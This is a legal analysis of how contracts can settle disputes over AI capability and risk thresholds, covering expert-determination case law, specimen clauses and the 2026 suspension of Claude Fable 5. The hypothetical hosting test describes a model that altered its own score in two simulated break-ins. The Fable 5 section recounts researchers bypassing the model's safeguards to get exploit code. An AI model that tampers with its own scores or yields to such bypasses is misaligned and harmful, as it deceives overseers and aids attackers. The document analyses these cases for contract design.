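A restriction that requires only a 10% probability is tolerable if someone soon determines whether it was justified. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model on its capabilities index held first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, a six-month procedure would span nearly four changes of leader. By the end, a licensee that won might get access to a model its customers no longer wanted, and a developer that won might get back a product its competitors had overtaken.

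A panel that rushes and misreads a few logs can take a safe product offline or leave a dangerous one running. Some older industries reduce this risk by having someone rule quickly on what the parties must do now, while letting a court or tribunal rule later on who was right.

### Fast procedures in other industries

The time limits below come from published rules. The issuing bodies revise these rules, so the parties should check the current edition of any they adopt.

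| Procedure | Usual time limit | Effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| UK construction adjudication | 28 days from referral | Binding until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it |
| Dispute board, FIDIC contracts (2017) | 84 days from referral | Binding at once, and final if neither party objects within 28 days |
| Emergency arbitration, Singapore International Arbitration Centre (2025) | 14 days from appointment | Temporary, and the full tribunal can change it |
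| Streamlined arbitration, same rules | Three months from the tribunal's formation | Final award |
| Expert determination, World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Depends on what the parties agree | Binding unless the parties agree otherwise |
| UK Digital Dispute Resolution Rules (2021) | 30 days from appointment, as a target | Final award or expert decision |

British construction adjudication is probably the best model for a threshold clause. Since 1998, either party to most construction contracts has had a statutory right to send a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The loser must obey the decision but can then start a full court case or arbitration. Courts usually enforce these decisions without a trial, even if the adjudicator made a mistake. They refuse mainly when the adjudicator had no jurisdiction or was seriously unfair to one side. The statute doesn't cover AI licences,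 so the parties would have to write a similar scheme into their contract.

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large building projects. Its dispute boards are slower, and their 84-day period is longer than the median lead in AI. But a FIDIC board normally sits for the whole project, so it knows the site before a dispute arises. An AI panel could prepare similarly by installing the harness and rehearsing the test when the parties sign the contract.

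Emergency arbitration suits the temporary restriction, because the emergency arbitrator decides only what should happen until the main tribunal can act. The digital rules, which English lawyers wrote for disputes over things like cryptocurrency, also let parties agree to be bound by an automatic process. A threshold clause could make the custodian's computed score binding unless someone objects within a few days. There is no public record of any of these procedures being used to settle a dispute over an AI threshold.

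### Comply now, argue later

*Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd*, a dispute over a shop in Liverpool, shows why a contract should state whether a quick decision is also final. The lease let the landlord certify each year what the tenant, Blacks, owed for services, and made the certificate "conclusive" except in cases of manifest or mathematical error or fraud. Blacks had previously paid £55,000, but the landlord's certificate of January 2019 was for £400,000 (Campbell, 2023). Blacks refused to pay because it considered some of the work unnecessary.

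In *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023), four of the five UK Supreme Court judges held that Blacks, the tenant, had to pay the landlord's charge at once but could then sue to get the money back, according to the case summary. They rejected the landlord's view that "conclusive" meant Blacks could never dispute the charge, and Blacks' view that it could dispute the charge before paying. The majority noted that the lease let Blacks inspect the landlord's invoices for up to 12 months, which would have little purpose if Blacks could not act on what it found. They also doubted that Blacks had agreed to let the landlord be the final judge of its own bill.

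The fifth judge, Lord Briggs, would have made the certificate final, because a landlord can reasonably want to avoid costly lawsuits over service charges. Bond (2023) prefers his view in *Between Scylla and Charybdis in Contractual Interpretation* and argues that the majority rewrote the bargain, since the lease doesn't distinguish between paying now and owing the money in the end.

If the hosting contract made the cloud provider's certificate of danger "conclusive", the developer would face the same uncertainty. It would probably have to accept the suspension, but its right to recover lost sales later might depend on the rest of the contract. The parties can avoid this problem with two sentences, one requiring immediate compliance and the other stating what the losing party can recover afterwards.

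"Comply now, argue later" works for money because the recipient can repay it. It also works fairly well for API access, which the developer can switch off. It fails for model weights, since a licensee that has copied them can keep using them whatever a tribunal decides. It also fails for training methods, because engineers can't forget what they have read. A provisional decision should therefore never require a party to hand over weights, disclose methods or delete a checkpoint. If a dispute involves any of these, the developer should keep the material intact until the final decision.

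Nobody can undo a break-in at a hospital either, which is the main reason to allow a quick restriction in the hosting contract.

### When an expert's decision fails

English courts normally hold parties to an expert's decision even if it is wrong. Saidov explains that before the mid-1970s a material mistake was enough to overturn such a decision. The law then changed, partly because experts became liable for negligence, so a party harmed by a careless valuation could sue the valuer instead.

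If an AI contract makes the panel immune from such claims and its decision final, a party harmed by a careless decision has no remedy against anyone. Parties that protect their panel should therefore consider allowing challenges for obvious errors.

Fraud, collusion and actual bias invalidate a decision even if the contract doesn't mention them. The harder cases depend on whether the expert made a mistake or departed from instructions. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), an expert had to work out a company's sales and left out certain transactions. The decision stood because the parties had left the expert to judge which sales counted. In *Macro v Thompson* (1996), a valuer priced one company's shares using another company's assets. That decision failed because the valuer hadn't done what the parties asked.

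*Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), a case about a cargo of gasoil, is closer to AI testing. The contract set a maximum density and named the method for measuring it. The inspectors used a newer and more accurate method, and the cargo passed. Both sides agreed that it would also have passed under the named method, but the Court of Appeal held that the result didn't bind the buyer. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2010) explains that any departure from instructions has this effect unless it is so trivial that it could make no difference to either party. *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) is closer still, because the material departure there was the use of "almost equivalent" software.

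A panel deciding an AI dispute could therefore have its whole decision set aside if it replaced the agreed harness with a better one. Evaluators often update their software, so this could easily happen by accident. The parties can reduce the risk by agreeing that a departure from the agreed harness invalidates the decision only if it could have changed the outcome. For example, if a model scores 91% against a threshold of 80% and the new harness affected only 12 of 1,000 attempts, the change can't have moved the score across the threshold.

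The parties should also limit what a successful challenge undoes. Saidov thinks that in English law, an expert who departs from instructions probably invalidates the whole decision, but if the expert goes beyond the mandate, only the excess part may be invalid. An arbitrator should be able to send back the affected jobs without discarding the rest of the test.

A decision can also fail because it is unclear, arrives late or lacks reasons the contract requires. A tight deadline can therefore cause another dispute. If the panel has 42 days and takes 43, the loser may argue that the decision is void. The contract should state that a late decision is still valid unless a party asked for a replacement panel before the decision arrived.

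### WH Holding v London Stadium: what counts as a manifest error

Many contracts add one more ground of challenge, *manifest error*. The leading recent case concerns West Ham United, a football club that plays in the 2012 Olympic stadium. The club's owner, WH Holding, had agreed to pay the stadium company, E20, a share of the proceeds if the club's main shareholders sold shares at a high enough price. In November 2021 a new investor paid those shareholders £25.8 million for 187 shares. He also paid one of them £18 million for an option to buy another 1,022 shares, but never exercised it.

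Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026) explains that the contract extrapolated a value for the whole club from the price of the shares in the deal, and that E20 received a payment only if that value exceeded £125 million.

| Part of the deal | Implied value of the club | Owed to E20 if treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | £475 million | £2.5 million |
| Option | £60.5 million | Nothing |

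WH Holding accepted that it owed the £2.5 million. E20 wanted to treat the sale and the option as one transaction, add the two values to get £535.5 million, and charge an extra £3.6 million for the option. But the definition listed the valuation methods as alternatives, joined by "or". The parties sent the dispute to a senior barrister acting as an expert, whose decision would be binding "in the absence of manifest error". He agreed with E20 in February 2023.

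In January 2025 the High Court held that the expert's decision wasn't binding. Paul Mitchell KC, sitting as a deputy judge, found that the expert had wrongly blended two alternative valuations and treated two transactions as one. Mitchell accepted that he was not hearing an appeal, as Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v E20 Stadium LLP* reports, but he considered both errors unarguably contrary to the contract.

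The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him on 23 February 2026. According to CMS's *Court of Appeal confirms test for “manifest error” in football expert determination*, Lord Justice Phillips held that an error is manifest only if, after a limited investigation, it is so obvious that it would "admit of no difference of opinion". The error must also be obviously capable of affecting the result. Phillips accepted that he might have agreed with WH Holding if he had been interpreting the contract himself. But the expert's reading was arguable, so the extra £3.6 million remained due.

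Mitchell had called the contract's provisions "admirably clear", according to Macfarlanes' *A false start*, but Phillips disagreed. If two courts can differ even about whether a contract is clear, a losing party will often believe its case is strong enough to be worth a challenge.

WH Holding also argued that a formula has one right answer, so any misreading of it must be a manifest error. Phillips rejected this, which matters for AI because threshold clauses contain many formulas. If the panel adopts an arguable reading of "attempt" or "human help", a court will probably not overturn the score, even if it would have read the words differently.

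E20 argued unsuccessfully that the court should look for manifest errors mostly on paper, without full argument from both sides. According to *Manifesting grounds for challenge* (Hanke, 2026), Phillips held that a manifest-error clause doesn't prevent an ordinary trial. The court first decides whether there was an error and then whether it was obvious, so even a narrow ground of challenge can lead to a long lawsuit.

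This dispute took more than three years from the expert's decision. WH Holding waited ten months to sue, and the High Court ruled 13 months later. E20 filed its appeal in February 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard it in November, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *WH Holding Ltd (claimant/respondent) v London Stadium LLP (formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* (2025). At the pace Epoch measured, the lead in AI would have changed about 22 times in that time. The delay did less harm than it might have because WH Holding had paid E20 in early 2023 and contested the decision afterwards, as City AM's *Owners of London Stadium forced to pay West Ham United £3.6m* reports.

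Challenges for manifest error can succeed. Hanke contrasts *Nawaz-Khan v UAP* (2026), in which the judge found that an expert had ignored the "obvious" meaning of a clause and followed an "irrational" calculation. Here is how the English cases might apply to the software licence:

| What the panel did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Counted 790 successes in 1,000 attempts but wrote 809 | The decision fails if the contract allows challenges for manifest error |
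| Decided that restarting a crashed run isn't "human help" | The decision stands, because the reading is arguable |
| Used a newer harness without permission | The decision fails, even if the score would have been the same |
| Put too much weight on one ambiguous log | The decision stands |
| Included a member who secretly favoured the developer | The decision fails if the licensee can prove actual bias |

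Ashurst's *Manifest Error in Expert Determination* points out that the parties may use the contract to widen or narrow the grounds of challenge. For instance, they could allow challenges to any arithmetic mistake, obvious or not, but none to the panel's reading of a log.

### Fair procedure when the contract is silent

In *Owen Pell v Bindi* (2008), an expert decided that one company owed another £53,487.65 plus tax, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. The losing company refused to pay, arguing that the contract implied a duty to follow *natural justice*, the basic rules of fair procedure, and that the expert had been biased. The judge declined to imply that duty because doing so would undermine the purpose of the agreement, according to Building's *Don't use an independent expert to resolve a dispute*.

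Commentators differ on how fair an expert's procedure must be. Saidov believes experts have an implied duty to act fairly and that an unfair procedure can invalidate their decision. Brewer Consulting's *Grounds For Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2008) finds no general duty to follow natural justice, but treats actual bias as a possible ground for setting a decision aside. The safest assumption is that an expert must be honest and impartial but need not hold a hearing or show one side the other's evidence.

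Australian law seems similar. CommBar Matters' *Private expert determinations and the requirement for procedural fairness* explains that an expert owes procedural fairness only if the contract expressly requires it. In *Jako Industries Pty Ltd v Perkins (WA) Pty Ltd*, the Supreme Court of Western Australia refused in April 2026 to set aside a determination that one party had attacked as procedurally unfair, though the ruling depended on the facts of the case.

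Experts may also investigate alone, and Haynes Boone notes that they generally have no duty to share what they find. An AI evaluator might run an extra test with another setting, find that the model does much better and rely on that result without telling either party. If told, the licensee might have spotted immediately that the setting gave the model the answers.

The contract should therefore let both sides see the provisional score and the evidence behind it, subject to the rules on secrets, and give them the same time to answer. It should also require the panel to disclose any test it ran alone. These steps need only a few days and can prevent a challenge that lasts years.

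### A hosting dispute from notice to final decision

Suppose the hosting contract again sets the threshold at 30 of 100 simulated break-ins. Outside researchers have given the model ten attempts at each break-in, and it has completed 27 of the 100. The provider gives notice on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The provider sends notice with its evidence and restricts the model to vetted customers |
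| 1 | 2 March | The developer preserves the checkpoint, its safeguards and all logs, and sends the custodian the hashes |
| 3 | 4 March | The developer answers the case for the restriction |
| 4 | 5 March | A duty member, chosen in advance, makes the first finding |
| 7 | 8 March | The Appointing Body draws three panel members |
| 9 | 10 March | The members fix the test protocol |
| 10–29 | 11–30 March | An independent team tests the model while both parties watch |
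| 30 | 31 March | The members send both parties the provisional result |
| 35 | 5 April | Both parties send written answers |
| 39 | 9 April | The members make their final decision |
| 42 | 12 April | The restriction expires if the members have not decided |
| 53 | 23 April | The window for challenge closes |

The duty member only has to decide whether there is at least a 10% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. This is easy to establish because the model completed 27 break-ins when given ten attempts at each, and more attempts may well add another three. The restriction stays in place, but hospitals and other vetted customers can still use the model to test their own networks.

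On 31 March the members report 31 completed break-ins, one more than the provider needs. The developer studies the logs and objects that in two of the break-ins the model only altered its own score. The provider replies that this still shows a useful skill. The members side with the developer because the contract excludes such cases, so the total falls to 29.

The team had stopped running attempts at those two break-ins when it thought the model had completed them. It now runs the rest of the 150 required attempts at each, and all fail. On 9 April the members find that the model has not crossed the threshold.

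The restriction ends that day, even though the provider still has two weeks to bring a challenge. Otherwise a hopeless challenge would extend the restriction by two weeks. An arbitrator can restore the restriction while considering a challenge that looks strong.

The provider might claim that the members misread one of the two logs. The claim would probably fail under the WH Holding test, because the members' reading was arguable. The provider would have a much better case if the members had skipped the extra attempts, because they would then have departed from their instructions.

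Testing is the tightest part of the timetable. To clear the model, the team needs at least 10,650 attempts at the 71 break-ins the model has not completed. It can do this in 20 days only by running many attempts at once, so the developer has to reserve enough computing power in advance. If the developer causes a delay, the restriction should last that many days longer. If the panel causes the delay, the restriction should expire on time unless the duty member finds that the danger justifies a short extension.

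### Paying for a wrongful restriction

The developer lost 39 days of sales because of a danger that the members did not confirm, and it will want the provider to pay for the full loss. But full compensation could deter the provider from acting on a 10% probability of danger.

Suppose a wrongful restriction costs the developer $20 million and a missed crossing costs the provider $20 million, not counting any harm to hospitals. Under the earlier cost rule, a provider that must pay full compensation has a reason to wait until a crossing is more than 50% likely. If the contract caps compensation at $2.2 million, the provider will act at about 10%, the contract's standard. The developer bears the remaining $17.8 million of the loss from a wrongful restriction, so it may ask for lower hosting fees or buy insurance.

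A provider with its own models might pay the capped $2.2 million to keep a rival off the market for six weeks. The cap should therefore apply only if the provider had the evidence the contract requires and acted in good faith. Otherwise, the provider should pay the full loss.

The parties can also put the hosting fees for blocked capacity into *escrow*, where a third party holds the money until the decision. The provider receives the fees if the model has crossed the threshold; otherwise the developer gets them back, and they count towards the cap.

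### The same timetable in the software licence

The licence needs different interim terms because nobody is in danger while the panel decides. The developer says its new model has ended the licence, and the licensee wants to use that model in the meantime. Whichever side gets its way during that period should have to give something in return.

Suppose the licensee pays $2 million a month, and the developer charges other customers $5 million a month for the same use of the new model. Until the decision, the licensee can use the model through the API. It pays the developer $2 million a month and puts the $3 million difference into escrow. After six weeks the escrow account holds about $4.1 million. The developer receives this money if the licence has ended; otherwise the licensee gets it back.

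This arrangement removes much of the incentive to delay, because the licensee pays the full price while it waits. It doesn't fully protect a developer that wants to keep the model for its own products. Interim access should therefore begin only when other customers can buy the model, and it should exclude weights and training methods.

| | Software licence (capability threshold) | Hosting contract (risk threshold) |
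|---|---|---|
| Position before the decision | The licensee keeps API access | The provider may restrict the model at a 10% probability |
| Money | Price difference in escrow | Fees for blocked capacity in escrow |
| If the panel misses its deadline | The licence continues | The restriction expires, unless the developer caused the delay |
| If the interim position was wrong | The escrow agent pays the winner | The provider pays capped compensation |

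The licence also depends more on review after the decision than the hosting dispute does, because a finding that the model has crossed the threshold ends the licensee's right to every later model. In the hosting dispute, either side can ask for a new test when the model or the evidence changes.

### More procedure or less

The case for more procedure is strongest when one person decides a dispute worth billions of dollars. Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court holds parties not bound by expert determination* (2025) warns that an expert's freedom to investigate alone increases the risk of a bad outcome without giving the parties more recourse. It suggests considering expedited arbitration, which has a sole arbitrator and a shorter procedure. Haynes Boone thinks an arbitrator would have settled the West Ham dispute sooner. That seems plausible because the dispute was about the meaning of a contract,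 but arbitration is less likely to be faster when the panel has to run a test.

Saidov argues that English courts already have too many ways to interfere with an expert's decision, and that these undermine the speed, low cost and finality for which parties choose an expert. Delay also has a commercial cost in AI.

The parties can calculate whether an extra step is worth the delay. Suppose each day of delay costs them a combined $500,000 and a wrong final decision costs $40 million. A step that takes ten days would cost $5 million, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of error by more than 12.5 percentage points. An exchange of written answers could easily do that, as it did in the hosting example, but a second exchange about the same logs probably couldn't.

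The parties should therefore put most of the procedure before the decision and keep the review afterwards short. Correcting a draft takes days, whereas WH Holding and E20 spent three years arguing about a finished decision. A longer review makes sense when the consequence cannot be undone, such as the release of weights, because the developer can preserve the material while it waits.

### Specimen clauses on timing and challenge

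These untested clauses continue the software licence:

> **(23)** From the notice until the determination, the Licensee may use a Covered Model through the Developer's API once other customers can buy it. The Licensee pays the licence fee to the Developer and the rest of the public price to the Escrow Agent. No interim term requires the Developer to hand over weights or training methods. **(24)** The members decide within 42 days of the notice, plus any time that clause 4 allows for a correction. A late determination is valid unless a party has already asked the Appointing Body in writing to replace the members. **(25)** At least nine days before they decide, the members send both parties the provisional score, their draft reasons and the results of any test they ran alone. Each party has five days to answer. **(26)** The determination binds the parties at once. A party may challenge it before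 the arbitrator within 14 days, but only for fraud, actual bias, manifest error, a mistake in arithmetic or a departure from instructions. **(27)** A mistake in arithmetic or a departure from instructions matters only if it could have changed whether the Trigger occurred. **(28)** The arbitrator decides the challenge within 30 days. If it succeeds, the members repeat only the affected part of the determination, unless fraud or bias requires new members.

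The hosting contract would replace clause 23 with the following:

> The Provider may restrict a model temporarily when it gives notice, but only as far as the danger requires. The duty member reviews the restriction within four days. The restriction ends on day 42, or earlier if the members find that the model has not crossed the threshold. Any delay by the Developer extends it by the same number of days. The duty member may also extend it once, by up to 14 days, if the members need more time and the danger justifies it. If the members find that the model has not crossed the threshold, the Provider compensates the Developer up to the agreed cap. The cap does not apply if the Provider lacked the required evidence or acted to favour its own products.

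## When several contracts and public authorities judge the same model

In the hosting dispute, the panel cleared the model after excluding two of 31 simulated break-ins, which settled the matter for one cloud provider. But a developer often sells a model through several providers, which resell it to their own customers, and each contract may have its own panel. A government can also take the model away from all these providers and customers at once, as the United States did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

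### Two panels, one checkpoint

Suppose two cloud providers, Alder and Birch, host the same checkpoint with the same safeguards. Both contracts use the earlier hosting contract's threshold of 30 break-ins and its rule against counting altered scores. Alder's panel is the earlier panel that counted 29. Birch's panel reads the same logs but decides that in the two disputed attempts the model got into the network before it altered the score, so it counts 31.

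Both decisions probably stand. Each panel's reading of the logs is defensible, so neither panel has made a manifest error under the test from the West Ham case. Because the finality rule protects both decisions, the contradiction between them is permanent.

| Party | What it must do | When it would be in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | Suspend the model | If it promised its customers the model without an exception for such a finding |
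| Alder | Keep hosting the model | If it suspends out of caution |
| Developer | Keep supplying Alder | If it guaranteed Birch that the model would stay below the threshold |
| Birch's customers | Find another model or another host | If they promised the model to customers of their own |

Suppose Birch's customers pay $5 million a month for the model. Birch keeps 20% and passes the rest to the developer. After the suspension, customers who account for $3 million of that spending move to Alder, which has the same terms. Birch loses $1 million a month and Alder gains $600,000. The developer loses $1.6 million, its 80% share of the $2 million in lost sales. Hospitals are not much safer, because an intruder can switch to Alder just as easily.

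If criminals use the model through Alder's servers, a victim will cite the finding of Birch's panel as proof that Alder knew of the danger. But if Alder acts on that finding, it breaches its contract with the developer.

### Four ways to avoid contradictory findings

| Method | Effect on Alder and Birch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One shared determination | A single panel counts the break-ins for both | One mistake affects every contract |
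| Joinder | Birch takes part in Alder's determination | More submissions, and rivals see more evidence |
| Passing the finding down | Birch's customers accept the suspension in advance | Customers bear a decision in which they had no voice |
| Recognition | Birch's panel adopts the count of Alder's panel | A race to reach the friendlier panel first |

A shared determination works best if the contracts share only the score and each sets its own threshold. One provider may be willing to host a model that completes 35 break-ins on a test, while another using the same test wants to stop at 30. If their contracts count some attempts differently, the panel can report a score under each rule.

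*Joinder* means bringing another party into a dispute that has already begun. A contract can't bind a company that never signed it, so every hosting contract needs a matching joinder clause. The clause should set a short deadline for joining, because the 42-day timetable gives the parties only five days to answer the provisional result, and a provider that joined on day 30 would want to reopen the test protocol. Providers that join could share one technical adviser, who would see the developer's transcripts on their behalf.

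Joinder covers only the providers, because nobody could hear thousands of their customers in six weeks. The customers' contracts should instead state what happens after a finding, and their deadlines should match those in the provider's upstream contract. If Birch must suspend within a day but has promised customers 30 days' notice, it will breach one contract or the other for 29 days. Customers will reasonably ask for something in return, such as a named replacement model, a refund for the unused period and the right to leave.

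Recognition is the cheapest of the four, but it can be unfair. A developer that wants to end ten software licences could first bring a case against the smallest licensee, which can't afford good experts, and then use the finding against the other nine. A fairer rule would apply the finding only to the developer, which takes part in every case, and to any licensee that had a real chance to join the first one.

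The parties also have to decide which findings spread. If a finding of "crossed" by any panel suspended the model everywhere, false alarms would add up. Suppose five panels examine a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly finding that it has. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Panels working from the same logs would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 20%. That is a good reason to let the first properly contested score apply to everyone instead of waiting for the worst one.

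### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

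Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the results to senior officials, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked for the tests. Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but also a competitor, so its report was open to the same suspicions as a provider's notice in the hosting contract.

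Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. A neutral panel could have checked Anthropic's comparison quickly by giving the weaker models the same task.

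Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in *Fable's return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.

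No threshold clause played a public part in this episode, but it shows how the wording of one could matter. If a hosting contract had let a provider suspend the model after "any successful bypass of its safeguards", Amazon's report would have triggered the clause. If the contract had instead required the bypass to give an attacker more help than existing models, Anthropic would have had a strong defence. Even a finding in Anthropic's favour couldn't have restored the service, because the order would have remained in force.

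The episode also shows a weakness in identifying a model by its weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a hash of the weights might not distinguish them. The hash also wouldn't reflect the new classifier. A panel that finds a *risk* threshold crossed should therefore record which safeguards were running, or others might apply its finding to a much safer version of the model.

The order covered foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too, which raises a harder problem. An American company that had been promised uninterrupted service might have argued that the law didn't require Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic would have replied that it had no way to comply more narrowly, which is a good answer if its account of the facts is right. A contract can avoid this dispute by excusing any suspension the developer can't reasonably make narrower.

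The contract should allocate the loss regardless of whether the government's order was necessary. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, so the lifting doesn't show that the order was wrong. A private panel ruling on that question would have to second-guess a security decision without seeing the evidence behind it.

### What customers got back

Little has been published about refunds, and most of it comes from users. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report, describes an email offering a partial refund to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), a Chinese report, says they had until 20 June to claim it. It also quotes a customer who had paid $220 for an upgrade to use Fable 5 and could get back only part of the price difference, while losing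 all access to the plan.

European customers had a firmer basis for a claim. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* offers customers in the European Economic Area and the UK a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to use. Because the 14 days run from the purchase, someone who had subscribed in May and built a product on Fable 5 in the model's first three days could not have used this right.

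When Claude Fable 5 came back, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, then extended this to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* links a $100 credit later in July to a different change, which took Fable 5 out of the cheaper plans from 20 July.

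Refunds of this kind cover part of the price but not the cost of disruption. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model. It advises companies to check every tool that might still send requests to a suspended model, including through aliases and automatic upgrades. A firm with a hundred such tools could easily spend more on engineers to check them than it had paid for the model.

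Customers who bought through a cloud provider depended on that company as well as Anthropic. Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's return to its own platform, but promised its return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only "as quickly as possible". A resale contract should therefore count the outage as lasting until the customer regains access, even if the developer has already restored its own service.

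Ordinary cloud terms give a customer little help in these disputes. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long let Amazon suspend a customer's use immediately if it determines that the use poses a security risk, with no service credits during the suspension. Google's standard cloud terms have long promised 12 months' notice before Google discontinues a service, with exceptions for changes that the law requires or that address a serious security risk. These clauses deal with the safety of the service and what its customers do with it. Letting the provider decide is quick, but the clauses give a panel no method for deciding what a model can do.

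Credits are no substitute for a negotiated remedy either, because Anthropic's *Promotion Credit Terms* let the company change or end a credit offer at any time without notice. A business that needs compensation should specify the amount in the contract.

### The limits of a private finding

A panel's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so its finding can't bind a regulator. If the panel clears a model and the government then orders a suspension, the developer has to obey the order. But a government might ask a company to hold a model back rather than order it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A contract that excuses suspensions "required by law" may not excuse a company that agrees to such a request, so the parties should decide in advance whether the clause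 covers written requests.

A private finding doesn't release a provider from a legal duty to report either. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. If intruders use the model to shut down a hospital, the provider must report it even if a panel earlier found the model below the contract's threshold.

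The parties also cannot use confidentiality to keep a hazard from the authorities. A clause that punished a cloud provider for warning the government would be hard to enforce and dangerous if it worked. But letting providers report directly to the government weakens the safeguards against false alarms. A provider that wants a rival's model off the market could take its evidence straight to officials, avoiding the panel's 10% standard and its compensation for bad faith. The contract can therefore require the provider to give the developer the same evidence at the same time, unless an authority forbids it. The provider should owe compensation for a report only if it knew the report was false.

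### How the EU classifies models

The EU AI Act has one of the few public procedures that resemble a threshold clause. It presumes that a general-purpose model has *high-impact capabilities*, and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will.

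With the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The provider must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the regulated class. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. A provider can request a reassessment of a designation if it has new reasons, but it must wait at least six months after the decision.

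The design is worth copying in two respects, in that a simple measurement settles most cases and the burden of proof then moves to the company that holds the evidence. The hosting contract could likewise presume that a model has crossed the threshold once it reaches a certain score, and require the developer to show that its safeguards make up for it.

The EU's classification itself would be a poor trigger for suspension. The model in the earlier training-compute example used about six times the EU's figure, and a contract that suspended every model in the EU's class would suspend most of the leading ones on the day of release. The classification is meant to let companies sell these models under supervision, with extra duties such as testing and incident reports. A six-month wait for reassessment would also be far too long for a suspended product.

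### Borrowing auditors from public schemes

New audit schemes could ease the shortage of neutral experts. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Approved bodies and registered auditors would be reasonable candidates for an expert pool.

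These auditors' staff are more useful than their findings. A certificate that a developer manages risk well doesn't show whether a particular checkpoint completes 30 break-ins. The developer would also usually choose and pay the auditor, and a cloud provider might never see the full report. These objections apply to any audit a contract might adopt, including one under Illinois' SB 315. Before relying on an audit, the parties should check that the auditor tested the right version, that both sides can see the result, and that the report will be ready when they need it.

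The White House Accord of September 2026 is a weaker foundation because it is voluntary. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that drops a voluntary commitment may owe its customers nothing, so a contract that relies on the auditor should separately require the developer to appoint one. The licensee could then also ask the auditor to confirm that the developer's register of checkpoints is complete, which is much closer to ordinary audit work than measuring a model's ability.

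### When a shared threshold looks like a cartel

A single panel for the whole industry would be the simplest way to avoid contradictory findings, but it carries the greatest legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival developers agree not to sell any model above a certain score, they are agreeing to limit what they sell, which could violate that law.

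*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September 2026, makes that kind of claim about the wider campaign to slow AI down. Four paying subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek an injunction and triple damages. They have no leaked emails, and their complaint instead treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

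Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead. They object that competitors are deciding the pace of AI development among themselves, though they don't deny that AI is dangerous and accept that safety may require slowing down.

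The companies did not immediately comment, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They will probably argue that publicly supporting an idea isn't an agreement, and that each had its own reasons for caution. That argument seems fair for the essay and the replies, but it would be much weaker for a signed contract with a common threshold.

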